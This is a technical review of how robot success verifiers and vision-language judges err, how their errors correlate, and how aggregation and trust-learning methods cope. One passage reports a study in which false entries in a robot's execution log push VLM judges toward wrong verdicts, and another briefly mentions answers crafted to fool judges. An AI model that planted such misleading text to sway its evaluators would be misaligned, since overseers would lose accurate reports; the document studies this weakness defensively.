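If half or more of the sensors are wrong, the combined result can be arbitrarily inaccurate. *Optimal Fault-Tolerant Data Fusion in Sensor Networks* (2022) simulated ten sensors, with one to seven of them faulty, and found that Marzullo's algorithm performed well as long as no more than a third were faulty. *A Secure Sensor Fusion Framework for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2021) uses the 2f + 1 count in a different method, which compares the readings within every group of N − q sensors when attackers may control q of the N. The count ensures that every such group contains at least one unattacked sensor.

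The limit f has to cover every sensor that fails at any time while the system collects one set of readings. Marzullo points out that a system that reads its sensors one after another could happen to read each one just when it is wrong. For example, a robot's arm may block one camera for a second and then another, and the system could read each camera while it is blocked. The readings should therefore be taken close together.

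## Audits: how often robot judges err and whether they err together

To calculate how often combined verdicts will be wrong on a real robot, a designer needs to know how often each verifier errs and how often the verifiers err on the same attempts. An audit measures both by running the verifiers on attempts whose outcomes are known independently. Wan and colleagues note that benchmarks for robot verifiers usually report a single agreement rate, which does not separate false positives from false negatives. The rate also depends on what the verifier looks at. In one case they cite, one verifier's accuracy differed by eight points between computer-generated videos and real recordings of the same tasks.

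### Success rules in simulators

Song and colleagues audited the success rules of 142 simulated tasks, and several of the faulty rules described earlier come from their audit. For each task, a language model wrote down what the instruction requires and, separately, what the rule's code accepts. It then proposed situations in which the two might disagree, 568 in total, built them in the simulator and ran the unmodified rule. In 183 cases the rule returned the verdict the model had predicted. A second model, which was given pictures of the scene but not the code, rejected about two thirds of these, leaving 61 distinct defects in 49 tasks. Two people checked and confirmed all 61.

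Forty defects cause false positives and 21 cause false negatives, but the proportions vary by benchmark. In RoboCasa365, 17 of 18 defects cause false positives, while in RoboDojo 9 of 12 cause false negatives. RoboTwin 2.0 has both kinds, and nearly half of its 31 defects come from checking a proxy, mainly the gripper command. Rules for quite different tasks can therefore make the same error because their code follows the same convention.

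Song and colleagues also used both the original and the repaired rules to score the same attempts by published policies. The table shows some of their results, converted to error rates by treating the repaired rule as correct.

| Policy and benchmark | Success rate, original rule | Success rate, repaired rule | Failures accepted | Successes rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, RoboTwin 2.0 | 46.2% | 42.3% | 8% | 2% | 0.90 |
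| LingBot-VA, RoboTwin 2.0 | 93.1% | 90.0% | 31% | 0% | 0.69 |
| GR00T N1.5 (30% of the data), RoboCasa365 | 37.7% | 33.8% | 7% | 2% | 0.91 |
| VPP, RoboDojo | 30.0% | 39.1% | 0% | 23% | 0.77 |

A verifier's error rate can change when the policy changes, so an audit can go out of date even if the verifier stays the same. The same set of rules accepted 8% of π0.5's failures and 31% of LingBot-VA's. A plausible explanation is that LingBot-VA, which rarely fails, has few obvious failures left, so those the rules cannot detect make up a larger share. Li and colleagues report a similar shift with a VLM judge. After researchers tuned a simulated controller, its success rate rose from 66.8% to 97.0%. Among failures in which the object hovered at the tray, the same judge accepted 31% before the tuning and 50% afterward.

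Song and colleagues found that their repairs didn't change the ranking of the policies. *Faster and Better?* (2026), however, reports 22 bugs and 4 design limitations in seven simulated benchmarks, where fixes could reverse the rankings. According to Li and colleagues, one rule accepted a bottle knocked off the table as a bottle placed in a bin. On one group of tasks, the revisions raised a baseline method from 0.4% to 53.2% success and from last place to first, although some of the bugs were in how the benchmark loaded instructions and starting positions, not in the success rules.

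### Vision-language judges on recorded attempts

Developers often ask a VLM to judge a real robot's attempt from a recording. *FailBench*, by Navasardyan and colleagues, is the broadest test of such judges so far. It contains 2,197 attempts from fourteen public sources, twelve of them recorded on real robots, with each source's own outcome labels. About three quarters of the failures occurred naturally, whereas most earlier benchmarks used staged or constructed ones. This matters because a judge can learn to recognise signs of staging.

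The thirteen detectors comprise six general-purpose VLMs, two models trained for robot work and five models built to detect robot failures. Six of them show the range:

| Detector | Kind | Balanced accuracy | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | General | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| Gemma-4-31B | General | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o | General | 0.69 | 0.38 |
| Guardian | Specialised | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| RoboReward-8B | Specialised | 0.62 | 0.24 |
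| RoboFAC-7B | Specialised | 0.51 | 0.02 |

Newer general models may do better. But scores also vary widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.90 on one set of tabletop tasks but 0.60 on contact-heavy assembly, where no detector scored higher and the average was 0.52, hardly above chance. In a video framed to capture the whole workspace, only a few dozen pixels may show whether a peg is fully seated. Cropping the video to the decisive region raised Gemini's average from 0.773 to 0.797, correcting 223 verdicts but making 160 correct ones wrong. Its assembly score rose only from 0.567 to 0.591, so cropping didn't solve the problem.

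More surprisingly, each of the five specialised detectors scored below the general model it was trained from, though two of the differences were tiny. Guardian nearly tied with its base model, but only because it did well on two test sets from its own developers. On the other eleven sets, it scored 0.596 and the base model scored 0.639.

RoboFAC-7B labels almost every attempt a failure, yet its developers reported 80.6% accuracy. In their test set, 79.7% of the attempts were failures, so answering "failure" every time would have scored almost as well. On a balanced sample from the same source, the model caught all 30 failures but also rejected 28 of 30 successes, giving it a Youden's J of 0.07, where 0 is no better than chance.

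### Which way the judges err

In studies that report the direction of error, VLM judges mostly err by accepting failures. The first three rows below come from the survey by Li and colleagues and the rest from *FailBench*. A dash means the summary gives no figure.

| Judge | Failures accepted | Successes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator in the Thea system | 6.7% of failed and 13.3% of unfinished checkpoints | None |
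| VLM observer in RoboTwin 2.0 | 61 of 101 | – |
| VLM judging can placement, after tuning of its instruction | 0% | 31.2% |
| RoboReward-8B on 30 staged household failures | 30 of 30 | No successes in the set |
| Gemini 3 Flash on the same 30 failures | 18 of 30 | No successes in the set |
| RoboFAC-7B on 60 tabletop attempts | 0 of 30 | 28 of 30 |

Before tuning, the can-placement judge accepted 26.1% of failures. Rewording its instruction removed these false positives on the test clips but made the judge reject almost a third of the successes.

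Navasardyan and colleagues read Gemma-4-31B's written reasoning to look for the cause of the bias towards "success". The model often identified the exact point of doubt, such as whether a toy was in a drawer or only at its opening, and then answered "success" without resolving it. They call this reading informal, and it covers only one model. They also measured the length of the reasoning, which averaged 1,868 characters for wrong answers and 1,464 for right ones, so the errors aren't explained by shorter reasoning.

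A check that an AI agent builds for itself can be much worse. Li and colleagues describe an agent that calibrated its own placement verifier on sixteen episodes. The verifier later reported success 699 times, and 91% of those reports were false. The high error rate may partly reflect how rare real successes were. But the agent stopped each attempt at the false success and recorded the success in memory as a fact. Its final score was 4.6%, compared with 15.5% and 23.6% for two other runs with the same setup.

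Human judgments are also an imperfect reference. In one study from the same survey, three users judged 30 generated simulation tasks and passed 80%, 63% and 41% of them.

### One cause, several wrong verdicts

High error rates would matter less if the errors fell on different attempts. But judges that share an input can also share its faults.

The most obvious shared input is the camera, as in the drawer example. More cameras help only if the judge uses them properly. In one *FailBench* example, grapes appeared to be in the gripper from one angle, but two other views showed them still on the table. Gemma-4-31B received all three views and answered "success". Looking for missing evidence seems more promising. Li and colleagues describe a simulated flying robot whose agent could write a short program to move the camera and inspect the outcome. False declarations of success fell from 25 to 5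 in 60 trials.

Judges also share the wording of the instruction. Li and colleagues also describe a test with 2,390 real-robot recordings, in which researchers rephrased the instruction and asked GPT-5.1 to score the same behaviour from 1 to 5. The score moved between clear failure and clear success for 15.3% of the recordings tested with individual words changed, and for 30.0% of those tested with the action described from another perspective. Reward models built for robots were much more stable, which is one argument for including them in a panel despite their lower accuracy on *FailBench*.

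Text from the robot's own software is a third shared input. Zhao and Yang (2026), in *Execution Logs Sway VLM Judges of Robot Progress*, showed three VLMs 240 short clips. People had labelled half of the clips as moving towards the goal and half as moving away from it. Zhao and Yang placed a false log entry beside the video and compared its effect with that of a neutral entry. To ensure that a judge was responding to the motion, they counted only clips that it had judged correctly both forwards and in reverse.

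| Judge | Extra flips from a false claim of progress | Extra flips from a false claim of a setback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.5 points | 12.5 points |
| Qwen3.7 Flash | 18.9 points | 38.0 points |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 35.2 points | 56.3 points |

All three judges' verdicts shifted toward what the log reported, so a single mistake, such as a controller reporting success after an object has slipped, can push a whole panel toward the wrong verdict. The judges weren't equally vulnerable, though. False claims that the task was complete, selected for their effect, overturned 37 of 73 correct verdicts by Qwen but had no detectable effect on Gemini.

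Warning the judge that the log might be wrong reduced GPT's flips after a false claim of progress from 32 to 1 out of 91. Zhao and Yang also tested accurate logs on the other two judges, which benefited less from them when given the warning. They recommend withholding the log when the judge is asked what the video shows. Their logs were artificial, and few of the robot judges they discuss receive such text today, so the study shows a weakness but not how often it causes trouble in practice.

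### Twenty-seven programs that failed together

Components can err together even without shared inputs. Software engineers learned this from N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system follows the majority output. The method depends on the programs failing independently.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether programs written independently also fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. They were not allowed to discuss the project with each other. Each version had to pass 200 tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

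Six of the programs never failed, and the worst was right on 99% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed. One pair of programs from different universities failed together on 325 tests, when about two would be expected by chance.

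The causes were mistakes that competent people naturally make. Several programmers forgot that three points can lie on a straight line in two ways, with the angle between them either 0 or 180 degrees. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which can give wrong answers in borderline cases because of rounding. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They didn't blame the specification, which had been debugged in an earlier experiment.

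They also warned that the result came from one small program and showed only that calculations assuming independent errors can overstate the reliability of N-version programming, not that the method fails. Supporters of the method attacked the study anyway, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had described it inaccurately. Interest has since returned because language models make extra versions easy to produce, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) points out. For robot success checks, the precedent suggests that having several programmers or models write the same check won't by itself make the errors independent.

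### Nine judges, about two votes

Kohli measured how independent the judges were in a panel of nine language models from seven developers, using only text tasks. In two datasets, a judge decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In a third, it chose the better of two explanations. Kohli took 1,000 items from each dataset and counted the most common label from 100 people as the correct answer for each item. In a fourth test, the models chose the better of two chatbot answers.

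For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation φ between their errors. If the judges are wrong on shares e₁ and e₂ of the items, then

φ = (share on which both are wrong − e₁ × e₂) / √( e₁(1 − e₁) × e₂(1 − e₂) )

Independent errors give φ = 0, and identical errors give φ = 1. If two judges were each wrong on 20% of items and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of items. With φ = 0.391, the average over the 36 pairs on the first dataset, both would be wrong on 10.3%.

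The effective number of verifiers comes from comparing variances. The average of n independent votes, each with variance σ², has variance σ²/n. If k votes have pairwise correlation φ, their average has variance σ² × (1 + (k − 1)φ) / k. Setting the two equal and solving for n gives

effective number = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For the nine judges, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18. Five judges would give 1.95, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise the value above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

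Correlated errors can make a majority vote less accurate. Suppose nine verifiers are each wrong 20% of the time. On 39.1% of attempts they all return the same verdict, and on the rest they err independently, so φ is 0.391. A majority vote of this panel is wrong 9.0% of the time, compared with 2.0% if all errors were independent. A larger panel would still be wrong at least 7.8% of the time, because all its verifiers would make the same mistake on that share of attempts.

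Kohli estimated the real loss by simulating judges that kept their own error patterns on items of similar difficulty but voted independently.

| Dataset | Effective number | Majority of nine | Predicted if independent | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 94.0% | 71.8% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 91.7% | 84.2% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 96.3% | 91.2% |
| RewardBench (chatbot answers) | 1.99 | 92.7% | 99.5% | 95.5% |

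The majority vote scored 7 to 22 percentage points below the prediction for judges that err independently. It beat the best single judge only on the first dataset, by a negligible 0.2 points. The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because nobody can identify that judge without having the correct answers.

The judges also tended to err together, which made their agreement weaker evidence. All nine gave the same label on 319 items in the first dataset, and 9.1% of those labels were wrong. If the judges had erred independently, about 0.02% would have been wrong. Choosing models from different companies barely helped, since the average correlation was 0.44 within a company and 0.39 between companies. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation to 0.456.

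Many of the items may be ambiguous, and the models may share a reasonable reading that most people didn't choose. But ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, because the effective number was only 2.67 even on items where at least 80% of people agreed. These results come from nine particular models judging text, so we can't assume that 2.18 also holds for robots.

### Can a better aggregation rule undo the correlation?

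Kohli tried replacing the majority vote with weighted votes. Weighting judges by accuracy, or by error rates estimated from their pattern of agreement, closed at most 11% of the gap between the majority vote and what independent judges would achieve. Setting the weights from the correlations between judges closed 21% of the gap on one dataset but did worse than a majority vote on another. Kohli concludes that no weighting can get three votes' worth of information from judges that supply about 2.2.

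Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *CARE*. Their method treats each judge's score as a mixture of true quality, influences shared by several judges (such as a bias toward long answers), and the judge's own noise. It uses the correlations between scores, without correct answers, to estimate how much each part affects them, and gives more weight to judges whose scores respond more strongly to quality.

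The CARE experiments used 11 to 20 fairly small language models as judges on twelve text datasets. On the six datasets with numerical scores, CARE always had the lowest error. Its largest reduction relative to a majority vote was 26.8%, but a plain average also did much better than the majority vote on that dataset, and CARE's error was about 9% lower than the average's. On each of the other six datasets, the CARE variant designed for yes-or-no judgments beat the majority vote, by 3 to 21 percentage points. The variant for continuous scores did worse than the majority vote on three of them. CARE also reduced the false positive rate on answers written to fool the judges, from 44–67% with a majority vote to 0–50%.

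The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Zhao and colleagues measure improvement over ordinary voting, while Kohli measures how much of the gap to perfect independence remains, so a method can do well on the first measure and poorly on the second. The studies also used different judges, and Kohli didn't run CARE. Kohli dismisses it, arguing that models from the same company are hardly more correlated than others, but CARE doesn't need shared influences to be grouped by company.

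Nor is Kohli's limit a mathematical law. The formula for the effective number describes an equally weighted average. Suppose an arm blocks the camera, and this inflates a VLM's score by c and a progress model's score by 2c. If both scores otherwise equal the true quality q, then

2 × (q + c) − (q + 2c) = q

The shared error cancels, even though the two errors are perfectly correlated, because the blockage affects the judges by different amounts. If it inflated both scores by c, any weights that add up to 1 would leave c in the result. Even when cancellation is possible, large weights of opposite sign amplify each judge's own noise, which may be why Kohli found this kind of weighting unstable.

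CARE also has to identify which of the judges' shared influences is quality, and by default it picks the strongest. If every judge in a robot panel depends on the same camera, the strongest shared influence could be the camera view, and CARE would then favor judges that the view misleads in the same way. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking the choice against a small set of examples rated by people. Nobody seems to have tested the method on robot judges.

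### How far robot judges err together

*FailBench* allows a rough estimate of how much robot judges' errors overlap. For each pair of detectors, Navasardyan and colleagues divided the number of attempts that both misjudged by the number that at least one misjudged. The average across pairs was 0.28, which they read as a sign that combining detectors might help.

Two independent judges that are each wrong a quarter of the time would have an overlap of 0.14 by chance. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma-4-31B, which err about that often, have an overlap of 0.27. Converting the overlaps among these two and Qwen3-VL-8B gives an average φ of about 0.22, which makes the three equivalent to roughly 2.1 independent judges. Their errors are less correlated than those of Kohli's judges, but still far from independent.

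Results from an actual vote fit this estimate. A majority vote of the three strongest detectors scored 0.78, compared with 0.76 for the best one alone and about 0.82 expected if their errors were independent. All three were wrong together on 134 attempts, about three times as many as would be expected by chance. On contact-heavy assembly, the majority vote scored 0.55, worse than the best single detector's 0.60.

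Pooled overlap can also mislead in the other direction. A judge that always answers "success" and one that always answers "failure" never make the same mistake. Their φ is −1, so the formula for the effective number divides by zero, which suggests the pair is infinitely informative when it provides no information. *FailBench* has a similar case, in which RoboFAC-7B and a small general model that leans towards "success" have an overlap of only 0.04. A useful measurement of joint errors has to count failures and successes separately.

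All of these judges use video. A more interesting panel would combine different kinds of evidence, such as a camera and a force sensor. *Symmetry-Aware Fusion of Vision and Tactile Sensing via Bilateral Force Priors* (2026) explains that cameras struggle when a robot inserts one part into another because depth is ambiguous, the gripper blocks the view, and contact forces are invisible. A force sensor avoids these problems, but its readings can also be ambiguous. *CoTacWAM* (2026) notes that a plug meets strong resistance both when it seats correctly and when it hits the panel around the socket, so its failure detector uses the recent history of force and motion rather than a single peak.

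This suggests that the two kinds of verifier fail in different situations, and experiments on robot control also suggest this. *Tactile Sensors Are an Effective Substitute for Wrist Cameras* (2026) reports that, without a wrist camera, touch raised success by 60 percentage points for retrieving an object from an opaque bag and by 31.7 points for inserting a plug. On placement tasks, the gains were at most 13.3 points and not statistically significant. But these figures measure task success with each sensor, not how often a verdict based on it is wrong.

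A non-exhaustive search found no published joint error rates for camera-based and force-based robot verifiers. To measure them, researchers would need both verifiers to judge the same attempts, with thresholds fixed beforehand on other data. They would also need a separate check of the true outcome, such as a person who inspects the part and tries to pull it out. They would then count how often both verifiers accept a failure and how often both reject a success, ideally with separate counts for blocked views and hard contacts. The attempts should come from the policy that the verifiers will judge, and researchers would need to repeat the counts as that policy changes.

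Suppose two verifiers each accept 80 of 400 failures. If their errors were independent, both would accept the same failure about 16 times. If this happens 40 times instead, φ on failures is 0.375, and requiring both verifiers to accept gives a false positive rate of 10% rather than the expected 4%. Some of the data needed to measure this may already exist. Four of *FailBench*'s sources recorded force or sound, which none of the thirteen detectors used, and the assembly collection contains 516 labelled failures. That would be enough for verifiers that each accept 20% of failures. But if each accepts only 5%, we would expect one joint acceptance in every 400 failures under independence, and a reliable estimate would require thousands of failures.

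## Learning how far to trust each source of feedback

An aggregation rule works better when it weights each verifier by its reliability, but that reliability first has to be estimated. An audit can do so, but a person or a better instrument must check each audited attempt, and the results can go out of date. Several methods therefore estimate reliability from the verdicts alone, with no record of which were correct.

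### Estimating accuracy from agreement

Two independent verifiers that are usually right will usually agree, so the amount of agreement carries information about accuracy. Suppose verifiers 1 and 2 are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂, on successes and failures alike. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

The agreement rate between two verifiers isn't enough to find both accuracies. Agreement on 82% of attempts fits two verifiers that are each right 90% of the time, but it also fits a perfect verifier paired with one that is right 82% of the time. Three verifiers form three pairs, whose agreement rates give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. These equations still have two solutions, because replacing every accuracy p with 1 − p leaves the agreement rates unchanged. To choose between them, we have to assume that most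 of the verifiers are better than chance.

The best-known method of this kind comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated error rates in patient records for which the true answer was not available. For yes-or-no verdicts, the procedure has four steps, which *SkillAggregation* (2024), a paper on combining language-model judges, sets out as follows:

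1. Guess two numbers for each verifier: the share of successes it accepts and the share of failures it rejects. *SkillAggregation* draws them at random between 0.5 and 1.
2. For each attempt, calculate how likely the observed verdicts would be if the attempt had succeeded, by multiplying the verifiers' individual probabilities. Do the same for failure. The first product divided by the sum of both is the probability of success.
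3. Recalculate each verifier's two numbers, using these probabilities in place of the true outcomes. An attempt with a 70% chance of success counts as 0.7 of a success and 0.3 of a failure.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Step 2 treats success and failure as equally likely in advance. A fuller version also estimates how common success is.

Return to the drawer, and suppose the VLM and the progress model usually agree while the joint-position rule often dissents. To keep the arithmetic short, give each verifier a single accuracy and let half of the attempts succeed. Over 100 attempts, the verdicts fall into four groups:

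| Verdicts | Attempts |
|---|---|
| All three agree | 49 |
| Only the joint-position rule dissents | 33 |
| Only the VLM dissents | 9 |
| Only the progress model dissents | 9 |

We can start by assuming that the majority is always right. The VLM and the progress model are then right on 91 attempts each, and the rule on 67. But this overstates the rule's accuracy, because on the 18 attempts where the VLM and the progress model disagree, the rule determines the majority and is always counted as right.

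The next round corrects for that. When the rule dissents alone, the odds that the other two are right are (0.91/0.09)² × (0.33/0.67), or about 50 to 1, which is a probability of 98%. When the VLM and the progress model disagree, their equal accuracies cancel out, and the majority is right with only the rule's own probability, 67%. When all three agree, they are right with probability 99.5%. The rule's new accuracy is therefore

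(49 × 0.995 + 33 × 0.02 + 18 × 0.67) / 100 = 61.5%

| Round | VLM | Progress model | Joint-position rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority taken as the truth | 91.0% | 91.0% | 67.0% |
| First update | 90.1% | 90.1% | 61.5% |
| Second update | 90.0% | 90.0% | 60.3% |
| Final | 90% | 90% | 60% |

With only three verifiers, a vote weighted by these accuracies gives the same verdicts as a plain majority, but the method also gives a confidence for each verdict. The confidence is 98% when only the rule disagrees but 60% when the VLM and the progress model disagree with each other, so a designer could send those 18 attempts to a person.

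Larger problems need more numbers to describe each verifier's reliability. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) describes models ranging from a full table of error rates to a single accuracy figure, and warns that the full table often overfits small datasets.

### When the majority shares an error

The same 100 attempts also fit a very different explanation, in which the joint-position rule is always right and the robot's arm often blocks the camera that both the VLM and the progress model use. In that case, the two camera-based verifiers are both wrong on the 33 attempts where the rule disagrees with both of them, and each is right only 58% of the time overall.

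The counts in the table are identical under both stories, so no calculation on these verdicts can show which story is true. Dawid and Skene's method arrives at the first because it assumes that the verifiers' errors are independent, and under that assumption frequent agreement means high accuracy. If the second story is true, the combined verdict is wrong on 33 attempts, and the method assigns 98% confidence to each of those mistakes. The designer might also remove the only perfect verifier because it appears unreliable.

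A small amount of information from outside the panel can settle the matter. If a person inspects five of the 33 disputed drawers, the camera-based verifiers should turn out to be right almost always under the first story and never under the second. Checking attempts at random would be less efficient, since the verifiers are unanimous on about half of them and both stories predict the same result for those.

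This failure also occurs with real judges, in a milder form. When Kohli applied the method to the nine language-model judges described earlier, it scored 70.7% on the MNLI dataset, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote. It beat the majority vote by 0.8 points on AlphaNLI, trailed it by 0.1 on SNLI and matched it on RewardBench. Kohli attributes the loss on MNLI to the judges' correlated errors, which can distort the estimated error rates.

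Some newer methods, including CARE by Zhao and colleagues, drop the independence assumption. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) models the dependence between language-model judges directly. Both methods still need an extra assumption to tell a shared error from a shared correct answer.

### Trust, ignore or invert

A robot can also learn whom to trust while it learns the task. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) does this with comparisons instead of yes-or-no verdicts. An expert sees two attempts and picks the better one. A neural network, called the reward model, learns from many such choices to give every attempt a score R, and the robot then trains on that score.

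Each expert k also has a trust value αₖ. The model assumes that

P(expert k prefers attempt 1 to attempt 2) = σ(αₖ × (R₁ − R₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. Suppose attempt 1 scores two points more than attempt 2. An expert with a trust of 1 should prefer attempt 1 with probability 88%. With a trust of 0, the choice is a coin flip and says nothing about the reward. With a trust of −1, the probability is 12%, so when this expert prefers attempt 2, the model counts it as evidence for attempt 1.

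Training adjusts the rewards and the trust values together so that the observed choices become as probable as possible. After one comparison, the trust value changes by

learning rate × (choice − predicted probability) × (R₁ − R₂)

where the choice is 1 if the expert preferred attempt 1 and 0 otherwise. Start from a trust of 0 and the same two-point lead. Choosing attempt 1 raises the trust by one learning-rate step, and choosing attempt 2 lowers it by the same amount. An expert who usually agrees with the reward model therefore drifts upward, one who chooses at random stays near 0, and one who is consistently wrong goes negative. Negative trust works like the negative weights in the optimal voting rule, except that here the training has to discover the sign.

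Hosseini and colleagues needed three additions to make training stable. They limited each trust value to between −1 and 1 because unlimited values grew until learning stalled. They divided all the trust values by the largest absolute value, so that at least one expert always had full influence. They also scaled each expert's contribution to the training loss by the absolute value of that expert's trust, which stopped the reward model from fitting random choices.

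#### What the choices can reveal

Hosseini and colleagues also prove when the choices determine the rewards and trust values. There are two conditions:

- A chain of comparisons must connect any two attempts.
- A chain of shared comparisons must connect any two experts whose trust isn't zero. Neighbours in the chain must have judged the same pair of attempts, and the two attempts must differ in reward.

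The second condition matters because the model's predictions depend only on trust multiplied by a difference in reward. If two experts never judge the same pair, reversing the signs of both one expert's trust and the reward differences in that expert's comparisons may leave the predicted choices unchanged.

Even when both conditions hold, the predictions don't distinguish three sound experts and one inverted expert from three inverted experts and one sound one, because reversing every reward and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged. Everitt and colleagues found the same problem with a single corrupted reward. The method starts every expert with a trust of 0.01, which presumably makes the reward model follow most of the comparisons at first. Hosseini and colleagues accordingly note that the method needs most experts to be reliable.

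#### Experiments with one bad expert in four

The experiments took place in simulation, and the experts were programs with access to the true reward. In the main tests, three of the four experts were reliable. The fourth either systematically preferred the worse attempt or chose at random. There were two robot tasks, opening a door and sweeping an object into a target area, and a third task of making a simulated cheetah run. Each result is an average of ten training runs.

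Hosseini and colleagues compared their method with three others that learn from preferences. PEBBLE treats all experts as equally reliable. RIME filters out choices that conflict with the current reward model and reverses some of the most suspicious ones. MCP blends comparisons to dilute the bad ones. They used a policy trained on the true reward as an upper reference.

| Task | Fourth expert always inverted | Fourth expert random |
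|---|---|---|
| Sweep into target | Close to the true-reward policy; PEBBLE fails, RIME and MCP in between | Similar to RIME for much of training, later somewhat better |
| Open door | High success; PEBBLE drops sharply | Strong performance |
| Cheetah run | Better than all three baselines, but below the true-reward policy | About the same as the baselines |

The gain is clearest when the bad expert consistently makes the wrong choice, because flipping those choices recovers a quarter of the data, whereas a filter can only discard most of it. The advantage is smaller when the expert chooses at random, because those choices contain no information to recover. On the cheetah task, the trust values were still changing when training ended, which may be why the method didn't catch up with the policy trained on the true reward.

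Another test used five experts on a walking task and varied both the mixture of experts and the number of comparisons, from 500 to 10,000. With two reliable experts and three random ones, the robot reached high performance at 10,000 comparisons, so random experts mostly increased the amount of data needed. Inverted experts were more harmful, and when they outnumbered the reliable ones, performance stayed low however much feedback the robot received. Some mixtures improved at 5,000 comparisons but got worse at 10,000. Hosseini and colleagues suggest that early mistakes in the reward model can steer the robot toward unhelpful data.

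The proof requires experts to share comparisons, but in the main experiments each expert judged different pairs. The trust values still had the right signs, probably because the reward network generalises between similar attempts, which links the experts indirectly. This is encouraging for robot learning, where people rarely label the same attempts, but the proof doesn't guarantee the right signs in that case.

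### Earlier work on unreliable teachers

Researchers in interactive reinforcement learning, where a person or sensor gives feedback on the robot's actions during training, had worked on the same problem for years. Their methods differ mainly in what they check each source of feedback against.

*MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) checks trainers only against each other. Each trainer says whether an action was good or bad, and the system combines their judgments into a verdict. Agreeing with the verdict adds to the evidence for a trainer, and disagreeing adds to the evidence against. The more certain the verdict, the more evidence it adds. Trust is (evidence for + 1) / (total evidence + 2), so it starts at 0.5 and reaches 0.75 after eight units for and two against. Early on, the verdict is a vote weighted by trust. As evidence accumulates, the system shifts toward multiplying probabilities,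 much as in step 2 of Dawid and Skene's method.

In a test with 1,000 yes-or-no questions and 50 simulated trainers, each of whom answered a tenth of the questions, this mixture was almost always more accurate than a majority vote. The exception was when all trainers were equally accurate, which left no differences to learn, and were right less than 75% of the time. In a separate grid-world test, five trainers who were right 70% of the time on average taught the agent about 90% of the best solutions, compared with about 70% for a single trainer. But the mixture also uses the combined verdict to decide how far to trust each trainer. If most trainers share a mistake, each repetition of it raises their scores and lowers the score of anyone who disagrees.

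Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills*, add the learner's own experience as a reference. For each action, the learner estimates the probability that the action is the best one, from the rewards it has received and from the feedback. Suppose that probability is 80%, and a trainer has praised the action three times and criticised it once. The trainer's estimated consistency on this action is then

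(0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1) / 4 = 0.65

The method repeats this calculation until the result settles, then averages over the actions that the learner encounters. In a small Pac-Man game with eight simulated trainers, whose feedback was right between 20% and 90% of the time, the estimates of all eight trainers' accuracy converged to the true values. The learner also did better than one that assumed every trainer was right 80% of the time. A single trainer who was right 20% of the time was about as useful as one who was right 80% of the time, because the learner learned to do the opposite of what the feedback suggested.

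#### REPaIR: correcting a camera that the arm blocks

A trainer can also be right about some actions and wrong about others. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Inaccurate Feedback* (Kessler Faulkner, Short and Thomaz) introduced REPaIR, which gives each piece of feedback a trust value based on the robot's state and action. REPaIR also needs a reward that is correct but rare, such as a bonus for finishing the task.

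After each episode, REPaIR looks up the highest total reward of any episode that contained the same action and feedback in the same state. It rescales that total so that the lowest on record becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. The result is the trust in positive feedback, and 1 minus the result is the trust in negative feedback. The robot keeps feedback with high trust, inverts feedback with very low trust and ignores the rest. The reasoning is that an action can't be disastrous if it was part of one of the best episodes so far.

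Kessler Faulkner and colleagues tried this on a physical arm that learned to grasp a cup. A vision system gave positive feedback when the gripper moved closer to the cup, but the gripper hid the cup completely in a quarter of the positions and partly in another eighth. In those positions, the system could report that a good move was bad. The correct reward came from checking whether the gripper closed fully after a grasp. If it didn't, it was holding the cup. When a criticised move appeared in the best episode so far, trust in the feedback for that move fell to 0 and REPaIR turned the criticism into praise.

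Over 40 episodes, the robot's total learning score averaged 1,788 with REPaIR. Without it, the score averaged 1,680 when the robot mostly trusted the vision system and 1,027 when it mostly distrusted it. With five runs per method, these differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.44). The experiment shows that the method runs on a real robot, but it doesn't establish that the method improves learning.

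#### Choosing a teacher for each situation

*Blending Imitation and Reinforcement Learning for Robust Policy Improvement* (Liu, Yoneda and colleagues, 2023) uses teachers that demonstrate actions instead of judging them. These "oracles" are existing policies, none of which is optimal. For every state, the method predicts how much reward each oracle would collect from there on, and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The learner imitates the most promising oracle unless the learner already does better or the prediction for that oracle is too uncertain. In those cases, it relies on its own experience.

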